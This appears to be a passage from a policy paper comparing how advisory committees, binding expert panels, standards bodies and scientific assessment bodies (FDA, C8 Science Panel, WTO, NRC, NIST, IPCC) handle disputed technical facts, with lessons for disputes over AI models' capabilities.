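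(The second column leaves out eight votes that committees later repeated.) After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 disagreements and more lenient in 8, close to the three-quarters that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 it had been stricter on 5 drugs and more lenient on 20. A no vote is therefore often followed by a delay. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes and 700 days after a no. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to look at the new evidence.

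Daval and colleagues raise three possible explanations for the 88% figure: the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, they may have predicted what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may have arranged the meeting to get the vote it wanted. A count of matching outcomes can't distinguish between them. The figure also covers only the products that the FDA chose to refer, and the FDA had become more selective. Committees considered 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

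The votes on safety measures for drugs already on sale are the closest parallel to an AI dispute, since a panel would often be considering a model already in use. The FDA departed from 3 of 26 such votes. Each time, the committee wanted a new restriction or a change to the instructions, and the agency declined to act. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a designer shouldn't assume officials will act quickly on a warning about a popular product.

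### Aducanumab

The best-known departure from a vote concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The committee's members felt that it did little to treat the disease, and 10 of the 11 voted against approval. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. Several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told The New York Times that it might be the worst approval decision by the FDA that he could remember. (He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which relies on public records that anyone can check.)

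The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote made the FDA's decision much harder to defend. Daval and colleagues cite the case to show that an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification. That damage is the main penalty for ignoring an advisory vote, and it doesn't always deter officials. The FDA also approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib without waiting for trial results, though its advisers had voted to wait.

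### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

An official can also avoid an awkward vote by not asking for one. The number of committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the bank Jefferies counted only seven in 2025, and that the FDA went against three of the votes. Its rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 had been 16%. Seven meetings are too few to prove that attitudes had changed, because at the old rate the FDA would go against at least three of seven votes about 9% of the time. No committee then met to consider an individual drug from July 2025 until 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, and that gap is harder to put down to chance.

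George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told industry audiences in September 2025 that he didn't think advisory committee meetings were needed. He said they took a great deal of work and were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, answered that a meeting invites views before a decision, while a letter explains it afterwards. Rejection letters would also not cover a case like aducanumab, where the complaint was that the FDA had approved the drug.

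When the FDA approved covid boosters for teenagers in 2022 without consulting its advisers, Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science." After he became commissioner, he held panels of scientists he had picked himself. One panel discussed a warning on hormone replacement therapy that he wanted to remove. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research group and attended, told KFF Health News that the public had no opportunity to review the materials or comment on them.

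Makary left in 2026, and Diamantas brought the committees back. One of the first disputes they took up was over Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had cancelled a meeting about the therapy in 2025 and then rejected it. On 29 July 2026 a committee decided that Capricor hadn't proved the therapy's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected it again in November, but cited "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A study of agreement rates would count this as agreement, although the FDA's stated reason went beyond the committee's verdict.

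The revival didn't guarantee rigour either. A week before the Capricor meeting, another committee narrowly backed letting specialist pharmacies make four peptides that the FDA had banned on safety grounds. The peptides had never been rigorously tested for their claimed uses, according to Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026), but the health secretary favoured wider access. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reports that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses.

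On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new advisory committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. Tidmarsh had dismissed them only a year earlier, and the main difference since then was who ran the agency. By 1 December the leadership was changing again, with Sara Brenner returning as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026). An AI panel that meets only when an official wants it to would be just as exposed to changes of leadership.

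### The device dispute panel

An ordinary FDA advisory committee advises the agency before it makes a decision. The Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel instead hears manufacturers' challenges to decisions that the FDA's device centre has already made. The panel originated in a 1997 law. The FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2022) sets out the procedure, parts of which may have changed since Congress amended the appeals law in December 2022.

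Before the dispute panel hears a case, the manufacturer should normally have appealed to lower officials, and an ordinary advisory panel should already have considered the matter. The dispute must be mainly scientific, so arguments about the FDA's legal powers and accusations of bias are handled elsewhere. The centre's deputy director then decides, in consultation with an ombudsman, whether the dispute panel will meet.

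The panel has at least six voting members. Three are generalists, who usually serve four-year terms, and the others are specialists in the matter at hand. One of the generalists is the chair, who votes only to break a tie. The FDA selects the members but excludes anyone who was previously substantially involved in the case. At the hearing, the manufacturer and the centre are both parties. Panel members may question the parties, but the parties may not question each other. Within 15 days, the chair sends written findings, a recommendation and any minority views to the centre's director or, in some cases, to the FDA commissioner. That official makes the final decision and can overrule the panel, even when the official is the director of the centre that was a party to the dispute.

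Manufacturers have hardly used the FDA's dispute resolution panel for medical devices. Nearly five years after the law passed, the panel had met over only one dispute, about a gel called Intergel meant to prevent scarring after surgery, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Medtech Insight's *CDRH Dispute Resolution Panel Set To Meet For First Time In Years* reports that the FDA referred two devices to the panel in 2006, after three years of inactivity. The panel's next meeting, on a gel for spinal surgery, came after a gap of more than seven years, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulatory Roundup*.

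The rules probably explain much of this. A manufacturer has to get through several stages and obtain the centre's permission, and the process ends with advice to the head of the organisation it is in dispute with. An ordinary appeal to a supervisor is quicker. For the more important decisions, the law requires the supervisor to decide within 45 days of the request if there is no meeting, but it sets no deadline when outside experts are involved.

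### Re-examination at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) committee for human medicines issues an opinion on whether the European Union should authorise a drug, and a company that disagrees has a right to a re-examination. Under the EU regulation quoted in older procedural advice from the EMA, the company has 15 days to ask for one and 60 days from receiving the opinion to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to reconsider. It must appoint a different rapporteur, the member who leads the assessment, and where necessary a different co-rapporteur. It must also attach the reasons for its conclusion to the final opinion.

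The company can request a second assessment without anyone's permission, and a different person leads it. The same committee still gives the opinion, so members may be reluctant to admit a mistake. But the European Commission makes the final, legally binding decision, usually within 67 days of receiving the opinion, according to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*.

The re-examination can take 120 days from the first opinion, which is too slow for many AI disputes. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months. An AI panel should also be free to run new tests, since they often take only days. In the parallel procedure for veterinary medicines, by contrast, the committee may consider only the points the applicant raised and the data available the first time, according to the EMA. The FDA also generally decides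 device appeals on the existing file.

### When advice is enough for an AI dispute

A non-binding vote can work well when the official who decides has no stake in the answer. Suppose a California official had to decide whether to seek a fine from OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the case depended on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The official would have no earlier finding to defend and would want good advice, since a weak technical case could fail in court. A committee could report on the model's ability and leave the official to weigh the public interest. The committee could be small. The FDA's device centre can send a written question to a few outside experts and put their written answers on file, and an AI regulator could do the same within days.

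The arrangement is much weaker when the official being advised is a party to the dispute. If the FDA's procedure had applied to Fable 5, the Commerce Department would have chosen whether to call a committee, who sat on it and what they voted on. Had the committee then found that Amazon's technique gave users nothing new, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have kept the export controls in place. The vote might have embarrassed him, but only if it was public, and a government that considers the evidence secret may want to keep the vote secret too. The same problem arises when a company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. A contract dispute like the one OpenAI and Microsoft were preparing for has no official to advise, so a non-binding vote would not settle it.

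Some changes would help without making the committee's vote binding. The developer could have the right to call the committee, as companies do in Europe. Someone outside the department could choose the members and approve the question. The committee could publish its vote, with any dangerous details removed, before the official acts or within days of an emergency order. The official would then have until a fixed date to accept the finding or give written reasons for rejecting it. Ideally, this official would be someone who neither issued the order nor reports to the person who did.

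If the law leaves the decision with the official who made the original order, the committee's factual finding should bind that official, who would still choose how to respond to it. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have restricted Fable 5 after a finding that the technique added nothing, but he would have had to defend the order on other grounds.

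## Panels whose findings bind the parties

The second form the body could take is a panel of experts whose findings bind the parties, unlike an advisory committee's vote, which an official can disregard. The parties agree to accept the findings before they know what they are, or a law requires them to. The panel usually settles only a technical question, and courts or officials decide what follows from its answer. In one of the most thorough examples, three scientists spent about seven years finding out which diseases a chemical from a DuPont factory had probably caused.

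### The C8 Science Panel

C8, or PFOA, is a synthetic chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. From the 1950s the company released it into the air, landfills and the Ohio River. A farming family took the first legal action, after selling DuPont land that it turned into a waste site. According to *The C8 Health Project*, the family blamed the site for the deaths of almost 300 cattle and settled in 2001. Other residents then sued on behalf of nearly 80,000 people whose drinking water contained C8.

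The parties settled that case in 2005, on terms described in a later appeal ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022). DuPont agreed to filter the water and pay for a study of the community's health. The two sides would jointly choose three epidemiologists, scientists who study patterns of disease, to carry out the research and judge the results. For each disease, the panel had to report either a "probable link" or no probable link. A probable link meant that a connection between C8 and the disease among these residents was more likely than not, on the weight of the available evidence. By agreeing to this standard, the parties chose in advance how to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger, which dealt with Cranor's objection.

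The parties chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Brown University and Kyle Steenland of Emory University for the C8 Science Panel. The settlement paid for the panel's work, but the parties did not direct it, according to the panel's *The Science Panel*.

The residents made the research possible by voting to require a full medical examination from anyone who wanted a share of the cash award. In a single year, an independent company collected questionnaires and blood samples from about 69,000 people. The panel then ran its own studies and released the results as it finished them. It combined them with other research and decided on each disease in a separate, later step, so outsiders could see the new data before the panel's decisions.

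The research cost DuPont $33 million, according to a 2016 article by Nathaniel Rich in The New York Times Magazine. The residents had promised not to sue until it was over, so people who were already ill had to wait years for a chance at compensation.

The panel first found a probable link between PFOA and high blood pressure in pregnancy. That finding obliged DuPont to pay up to $235 million to monitor residents' health, as Holtcamp (2012) reports in *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination*. In April 2012 the C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) added testicular and kidney cancer, but none of the other cancers it had considered. By the end of the year the panel had also added thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis and high cholesterol. It found no probable link for about 50 other diseases.

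The findings bound both sides. When residents sued over a disease the panel had linked to C8, DuPont could not deny that C8 can cause it, though it could still argue that something else had made that person ill. Residents with any of the other 50 or so diseases could never sue DuPont over C8, even if later research showed a connection.

About 3,500 residents with linked diseases sued, and the parties disputed exactly what DuPont had accepted. The company wanted to tell juries that a person's exposure had been too low to cause cancer. The trial court refused, because the settlement covered everyone whose water had contained at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8, and the panel's findings applied to all of them. DuPont complained that this reading had "eliminated the heart of a critical defense". It lost three trials and in 2017 settled the remaining cases for about $671 million. The panel's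 findings did not decide the individual cases, though. More residents sued later, and at one trial in 2020 the jury awarded $40 million to a man who had had testicular cancer twice but couldn't agree about a woman with kidney cancer.

A developer might accept a panel's finding about a version of an AI model without safeguards, then argue that the finding doesn't apply to the public version. The agreement or law that sets up the panel should therefore specify which versions a finding covers.

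Scientists still disagree about some of the links. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, a 2025 review, argues that the evidence doesn't show that C8 causes kidney cancer or thyroid disease, and that people mistake the panel's findings for settled science. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans in 2023, although it relied mainly on animal and laboratory evidence and called the evidence from people limited. The settlement takes no account of later research in either direction. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to divide the cost of past pollution. But it would be dangerous to treat a finding that an AI model lacks some ability as equally final, because someone may discover a better way to elicit that ability a month later.

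### Scientists who advise a judge

A court can appoint scientists without the parties' consent. In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them connective tissue diseases such as lupus. Sam Pointer, the federal judge in Alabama who managed the cases before trial, appointed four scientists in 1996 under a rule that lets judges call their own expert witnesses. A separate committee suggested candidates, and the parties could comment on them. Pointer asked the four to assess whether existing research showed that implants caused these diseases or immune system disorders.

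The four scientists heard from experts on both sides but didn't examine patients, which helps explain why they needed only about two years. In late 1998 they reported no convincing evidence of a link. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

This report did not bind anyone. Lawyers questioned the scientists on video for use at trials around the country, and any jury could have disbelieved them. The women's lawyers objected that one of the four scientists had financial dealings with a defendant, Bristol-Myers Squibb, but Pointer kept the report. The report greatly weakened the remaining claims, but it came too late to help Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

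Scientists have a similar role at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose food-safety agreement requires governments to base import restrictions on scientific evidence. When one government challenges another's restriction, a panel hears the case. The panel normally has three members, none from a country in the dispute unless the parties agree otherwise, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). It chooses scientific experts after consulting both sides. It may also set up a group of experts to write a joint report, but no panel had done so by August 2022, according to the WTO. In a case about beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the panel preferred to question scientists individually to hear a range of opinions. Individual questioning would suit an AI dispute too, since a joint report can hide disagreement.

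The WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals, set two limits on the use of experts. First, scientists may assess how risky an import is, but only the panel may decide whether a measure gives a country the level of protection it has chosen, because that is a legal question. The second limit came from a case that the United States brought against Japan over rules on imported farm products. The panel used its experts' advice to rule against Japan on a point the United States had never argued. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, because a panel may use experts to understand a party's case but not to make the case for it. This second limit would be too strict in an AI dispute. If neither the developer nor the government asked for an obvious test, the public would suffer from the omission, so the panel should be free to run the test and let both sides comment on the result.

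The beef dispute also shows how the choice of experts can ruin a case. The European Union lost in 1998 but kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, and the United States and Canada imposed tariffs on European goods in response. The EU later argued that new evidence justified the ban and that the tariffs should end. Two scientists advising the new panel had taken part in the international safety assessments that the EU was contesting. The WTO Appellate Body held in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) that choosing them had been unfair to the EU. It reversed the panel's main scientific findings, which had taken the panel three years, and could not determine whether the ban was justified.

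### Technical experts as judges

When someone contests a reactor licence at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a licensing board of three usually hears the dispute. One member must be qualified in running administrative proceedings, and the other two have technical or other expertise relevant to the issues, according to eCFR's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards*. This mix would also suit AI disputes, because a lawyer could keep the procedure fair while the other members could tell when a test was badly designed. However, the board members are NRC employees, and the commissioners who appoint them can review their decisions.

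The people contesting the licence frame the questions. Anyone directly affected by the decision can ask for a hearing, but must submit "contentions", which are specific claims that something is wrong with the application. The board decides which contentions to admit and then hears evidence on those.

The hearings have often taken years. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) complains that many of the problems have no connection with any important safety or environmental issue. The NRC's own *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) acknowledged that hearings sometimes ran far beyond the agency's non-binding target dates. Under a rule that the NRC finalised on 30 October, most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested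 Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Much of the time saving comes from starting a hearing soon after the board admits a contention, instead of waiting for NRC staff to finish their review. An AI body could likewise start testing a disputed claim while the regulator was still evaluating the rest of the model.

Companies have a much faster method, called expert determination. When a business is sold, for example, the price may depend on its final accounts. The contract can require the buyer and seller to accept an independent accountant's decision if they disagree about those accounts. The expert needs no legal training and often has only about a month to decide.

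This process is fast, but courts will rarely correct an expert's mistake. In the leading English case, Jones v Sherwood, the sellers of a company thought the accountants had miscalculated the sales that determined the sellers' payment. The Court of Appeal let the figure stand because the accountants had done what the contract required. A court can intervene if the expert acted dishonestly or answered a different question, and some contracts also make an exception for obvious errors. The expert normally has no power to make outsiders produce evidence, so the contract has to require the parties to hand over whatever the expert needs.

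| Body | Who picks the members | Who frames the question | What evidence it can get | Time taken | How a party can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 Science Panel | Both sides together | The settlement | Medical data that residents gave to qualify for payment | 7 years | Not on the science, though courts interpret the settlement |
| Breast implant panel | The judge | The judge | Published research and the parties' experts | About 2 years | By cross-examining the scientists before a jury |
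| NRC licensing boards | The commissioners | The people contesting the licence | Documents and testimony that the board can order the parties to provide | Often years; the new target is 6 to 12 months | Before the commissioners, then in a federal appeals court |
| WTO panels | The parties or the WTO's head; the panel picks its scientists | The government that complains | Governments have a duty to answer, and a refusal may count against them | Officially 6 to 9 months, but 3 years in the second beef case | Before the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019 |
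| Expert determination | The parties, or a professional body they name | The contract | Whatever the contract obliges the parties to provide | Weeks | Only for dishonesty, answering the wrong question or, in some contracts, obvious error |

Expert determination fits a dispute between two companies about what a model can do. Each company can decide before signing whether a quick answer is worth the risk that an honest mistake will cost it money. OpenAI and Microsoft's planned panel on artificial general intelligence could have worked this way if they had given it a clear enough definition.

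### People who never agreed to the panel

A dispute about safety is different because a wrong answer can hurt people who had no say in the arrangement. A developer and a government might agree to accept a panel's finding that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, but a hospital that later lost its records to such an attack would not have agreed to that. The C8 residents at least had lawyers to negotiate for them and a court that had to approve the settlement.

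One reply is that a finding should bind only those who had a chance to contest it. American courts already apply a similar rule to verdicts. In the 2020 trial, the judge held DuPont to several points it had lost in all three earlier trials, and the Sixth Circuit approved because the company had had a full and fair opportunity to argue them. The judge could not have held a resident to a verdict from a trial in which the resident took no part. If an AI law copied this rule, a developer that lost before the panel would be bound by the finding in later cases. If the developer won, the hospital could still try to prove that the model was dangerous. Developers might fairly complain that only their losses would be final. A right to a new test whenever they changed the model would remove part of that complaint.

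A second reply is to let outsiders take part, as the NRC does. Its test of who may join works because only some people live near a reactor. Almost anyone could be a victim of a model that is good at hacking, so the same test would exclude hardly anyone and the hearing might never end. WTO panels may accept written arguments from outside groups but have no duty to consider them, which keeps cases manageable but gives outsiders little protection. AI panels would do better with a public advocate who has a budget, access to the model and the same right as the parties to propose tests. One extra participant would slow the panel much less than hundreds would.

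### Governments that can't give up the decision

A government may also lack the legal power to bind itself to a panel's findings. The US law on alternative dispute resolution lets federal agencies agree to binding arbitration, but requires them to consider avoiding it when a case raises significant policy questions or significantly affects outsiders. The Fable 5 dispute did both. In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not allow patent judges to make final decisions for the executive branch unless a Senate-confirmed superior could review them. A panel of outside experts with the last word over the Commerce Secretary would probably face the same objection. Many people would also object on principle, because voters can't remove a panel that misjudges a risk, as they can a government.

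The objection in principle is weaker if the panel rules only on facts and the official still decides how much risk the country should take. Congress could go further and allow an emergency restriction to continue only if the panel confirmed its factual basis. Congress grants officials these powers and can attach conditions to them, so this would not be an unusual surrender of authority.

One way to solve the constitutional problem is for the president to appoint the panel's members and the Senate to confirm them. The members could then probably have the last word, but the appointments would become political. Otherwise, a Senate-confirmed official would need to be able to review the findings, as the NRC's commissioners review those of its boards. A finding subject to review is not fully binding, but it can still carry more weight than an advisory vote. The NRC says that a board's decision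 takes effect by default even while an appeal is pending, and an AI law could treat the panel's findings the same way. The law could also require an official who overturned a finding to give reasons based on the panel's evidence, and a court could then examine those reasons.

Governments sometimes promise to obey outside rulings, as WTO members have, but they don't always keep the promise. In the beef dispute, the EU preferred years of tariffs to lifting its ban. A government that felt strongly about an AI model might also defy a panel, but it would have to do so openly and accept the consequences.

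Of the bodies compared here, only expert determination is fast enough for an emergency like the one over Fable 5. A law could let the government issue an order at once and give the panel two weeks to check the facts behind it, with the order lapsing if the panel found them wrong. The law would have to state whether the order stayed in force if the panel needed longer. The C8 settlement dealt with a similar problem by requiring DuPont to filter the water without waiting for the scientists to finish.

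## Standards bodies and scientific assessment bodies

Standards bodies and scientific assessment bodies regularly handle disputed technical facts, but they don't rule on cases. A standards body settles how people should make or measure something, and a scientific assessment body reports what researchers know and how sure they are. Neither could have decided the dispute over Fable 5, but a panel that had to decide it would have had an easier job if experts had already agreed how to test a model's hacking ability. These institutions have also spent decades getting experts who disagree to produce a single document.

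### How a committee agrees on a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to the management of AI systems. A committee of experts from interested countries drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. A draft passes the main vote if at least two-thirds of the countries active in the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

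ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on important issues from any major interest. A standard therefore doesn't need unanimity, but the committee has to try to resolve objections before outvoting the objectors. A national body that still objects can appeal to ISO's technical management board and then to its council, and ISO reviews every standard at least once every five years. These appeals and reviews concern the text of the standard or how the committee adopted it. A buyer who thinks a particular crane fails the standard for cranes would go to a testing laboratory, a certifier or a court, because ISO doesn't inspect products.

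The content of an ISO standard depends heavily on who sits on the committee that writes it. Committee work takes years and ISO doesn't pay for it, so large companies and government agencies can send people when universities and consumer groups can't. Members may also defer to whoever seems to know the subject best, which in one notorious case was an intelligence agency.

### The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG

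Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency, approved four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects the US government's communications and breaks into the communications of others.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as its random output, then multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying sQ by d would then give d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each result, but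 an attacker who knows d can try all 65,536 possibilities and then predict every later number. Nobody can feasibly work out d from P and Q alone, and the NSA never explained how it had chosen the points.

Cryptographers had reported before and around the time of publication that the output wasn't quite random. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference how the trapdoor would work. NIST kept the generator in its standard for years and told people to stop using it only in September 2013, after newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept d, though many cryptographers believe it did.

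NIST's director then asked VCAT, a committee that advises the agency, to examine how NIST made its cryptographic standards. VCAT brought in outside experts, who each wrote a separate report. They delivered these in June 2014, a month before VCAT agreed on its joint recommendations, according to a timetable by the NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015). NIST says the experts identified "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had let the generator into the standards despite known concerns. One of them, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, thought that few people might have used it but that the harm to NIST's credibility was considerable, Threatpost reports. However, the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. NIST formally removed the generator in 2015. In a report that February, NIST (2015) described how it had changed its process in response to VCAT and the public.

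### NIST's open competitions

NIST already knew a better method. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a replacement for its ageing encryption standard. It accepted 15 designs, published them all and asked the world's cryptographers, including the rival teams, to break them. After two rounds of public conferences and analysis, it chose a design by two Belgians and explained its reasons at length. That design became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001 and is still used almost everywhere.

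NIST also invited public comments on Dual_EC_DRBG, but a competition gives the people best able to find a flaw a strong reason to look for one. The rules of NIST's later competitions also required designers to explain where any fixed numbers in their designs came from, which the NSA had not done for P and Q.

Competitions can still miss flaws for years. In 2017 NIST accepted 69 candidates for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. One candidate, Rainbow, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens announced in February 2022 that he could break its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of SIKE, another remaining candidate, in about an hour. Both designs had been public for more than four years. NIST hadn't standardised either, so the damage was small.

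A fair contest does not guarantee that the organiser will behave well afterwards. In 2013, NIST proposed lowering some security settings of Keccak, the winner of its competition for hash functions (which produce digital fingerprints of files). Cryptographers objected so strongly that NIST backed down.

A body that wanted a trusted test of hacking ability could run the same kind of contest. It would publish several proposed test methods and reward anyone who could make a capable model look weak or a weak one look capable. One difference is that a developer can train a model on any test tasks that become public, so the organiser would have to publish the method and some sample tasks but keep the real tasks secret and have a few trusted outsiders check them. The contest could also take years. The 1997 contest took almost five years to produce a standard, and the two later ones took nearly eight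 each.

### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives companies broad duties, such as making high-risk systems accurate and robust, and relies on standards for the details. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. A company that follows such a standard can get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding duty unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission must first check the standard against the Act and list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

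The work is well behind schedule. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the standards weren't ready. The new deadline is the end of December, and a standard that meets it still can't give any company the presumption of conformity until the Commission finishes its review.

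The law firm CMS reports that critics think the shortcut weakens consensus by using a smaller drafting group and compressing steps, and that drafters inside the organisations expect it to seriously harm standardisation. The public can still comment on each draft. According to the European Ombudsman, a group investigating the process had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts even before the shortcut.

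These standards wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5 even if they were finished. The fast-tracked drafts cover topics such as trustworthiness, datasets and bias in high-risk systems, but don't specify how to find out whether a general-purpose model can break into a company's network.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The best-known scientific assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. The IPCC does no research of its own, but every six or seven years its unpaid authors read the published research on climate change and report what it shows overall.

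Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's assessments, but a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, completed in 2023, the bureau picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. It looks first for expertise, but also for a spread of regions, views and backgrounds.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. Experts and governments then review the second draft. The authors have to consider every comment, separate review editors check that they have done so, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments with the replies. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science drew 78,007 comments. Review catches many errors, but the 2007 report included a baseless statement that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, although reviewers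 had asked for better evidence.

The authors express their certainty in two ways. For any finding, they can judge how much evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high), and combine the two into a level of confidence from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
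| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested people in 24 countries and found that they tended to read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

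Each volume has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line, by consensus, in a meeting that usually lasts about a week. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing its sentences.

### Whether government approval distorts the findings

The most damaging episode took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates met to approve a summary on ways to cut emissions. They removed figures showing how emissions had grown in each income group of countries, because some governments feared the effect on treaty negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international agreements, complained afterwards that delegates had cut most of the summary's section on that subject and kept only what no government objected to. The material remained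 in the chapter, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

That episode seems to be unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts and found that the summaries generally grew by between 17% and 53% during government review and approval, although politically sensitive passages on which governments couldn't agree shrank. In the one summary the researchers followed from start to finish, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to governments' written comments. Some of the researchers had helped to run the IPCC's work on climate impacts, so they weren't neutral, and a longer text can also be vaguer. But their results fit the Berlin story. Governments rarely seem to get false statements into a summary, but they sometimes keep true ones out,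 especially about which countries are responsible for emissions.

Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved word by word, which matters in treaty talks. But this procedure would be a poor way to settle a dispute over one AI model, because the government that had restricted the model could block any sentence that made the restriction look unjustified.

### The International AI Safety Report

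AI now has two international assessments of its own, and neither gives governments a veto over the text. The countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned one of them, the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the latest full edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. The *Second Key Update* (2025), one of the shorter papers published between editions, specifies that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the project endorses no particular policy.

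When the experts disagree, the text records the disagreement. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition says that progress could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically, and notes disagreement about how much AI will affect jobs. This is more honest than a forced compromise, but an official deciding what to do next month needs to know which of those four outcomes is most likely, and by how much.

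### The United Nations' scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses existing research and may not prescribe policy. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which could put part of a case like Fable 5 outside its remit, since the Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

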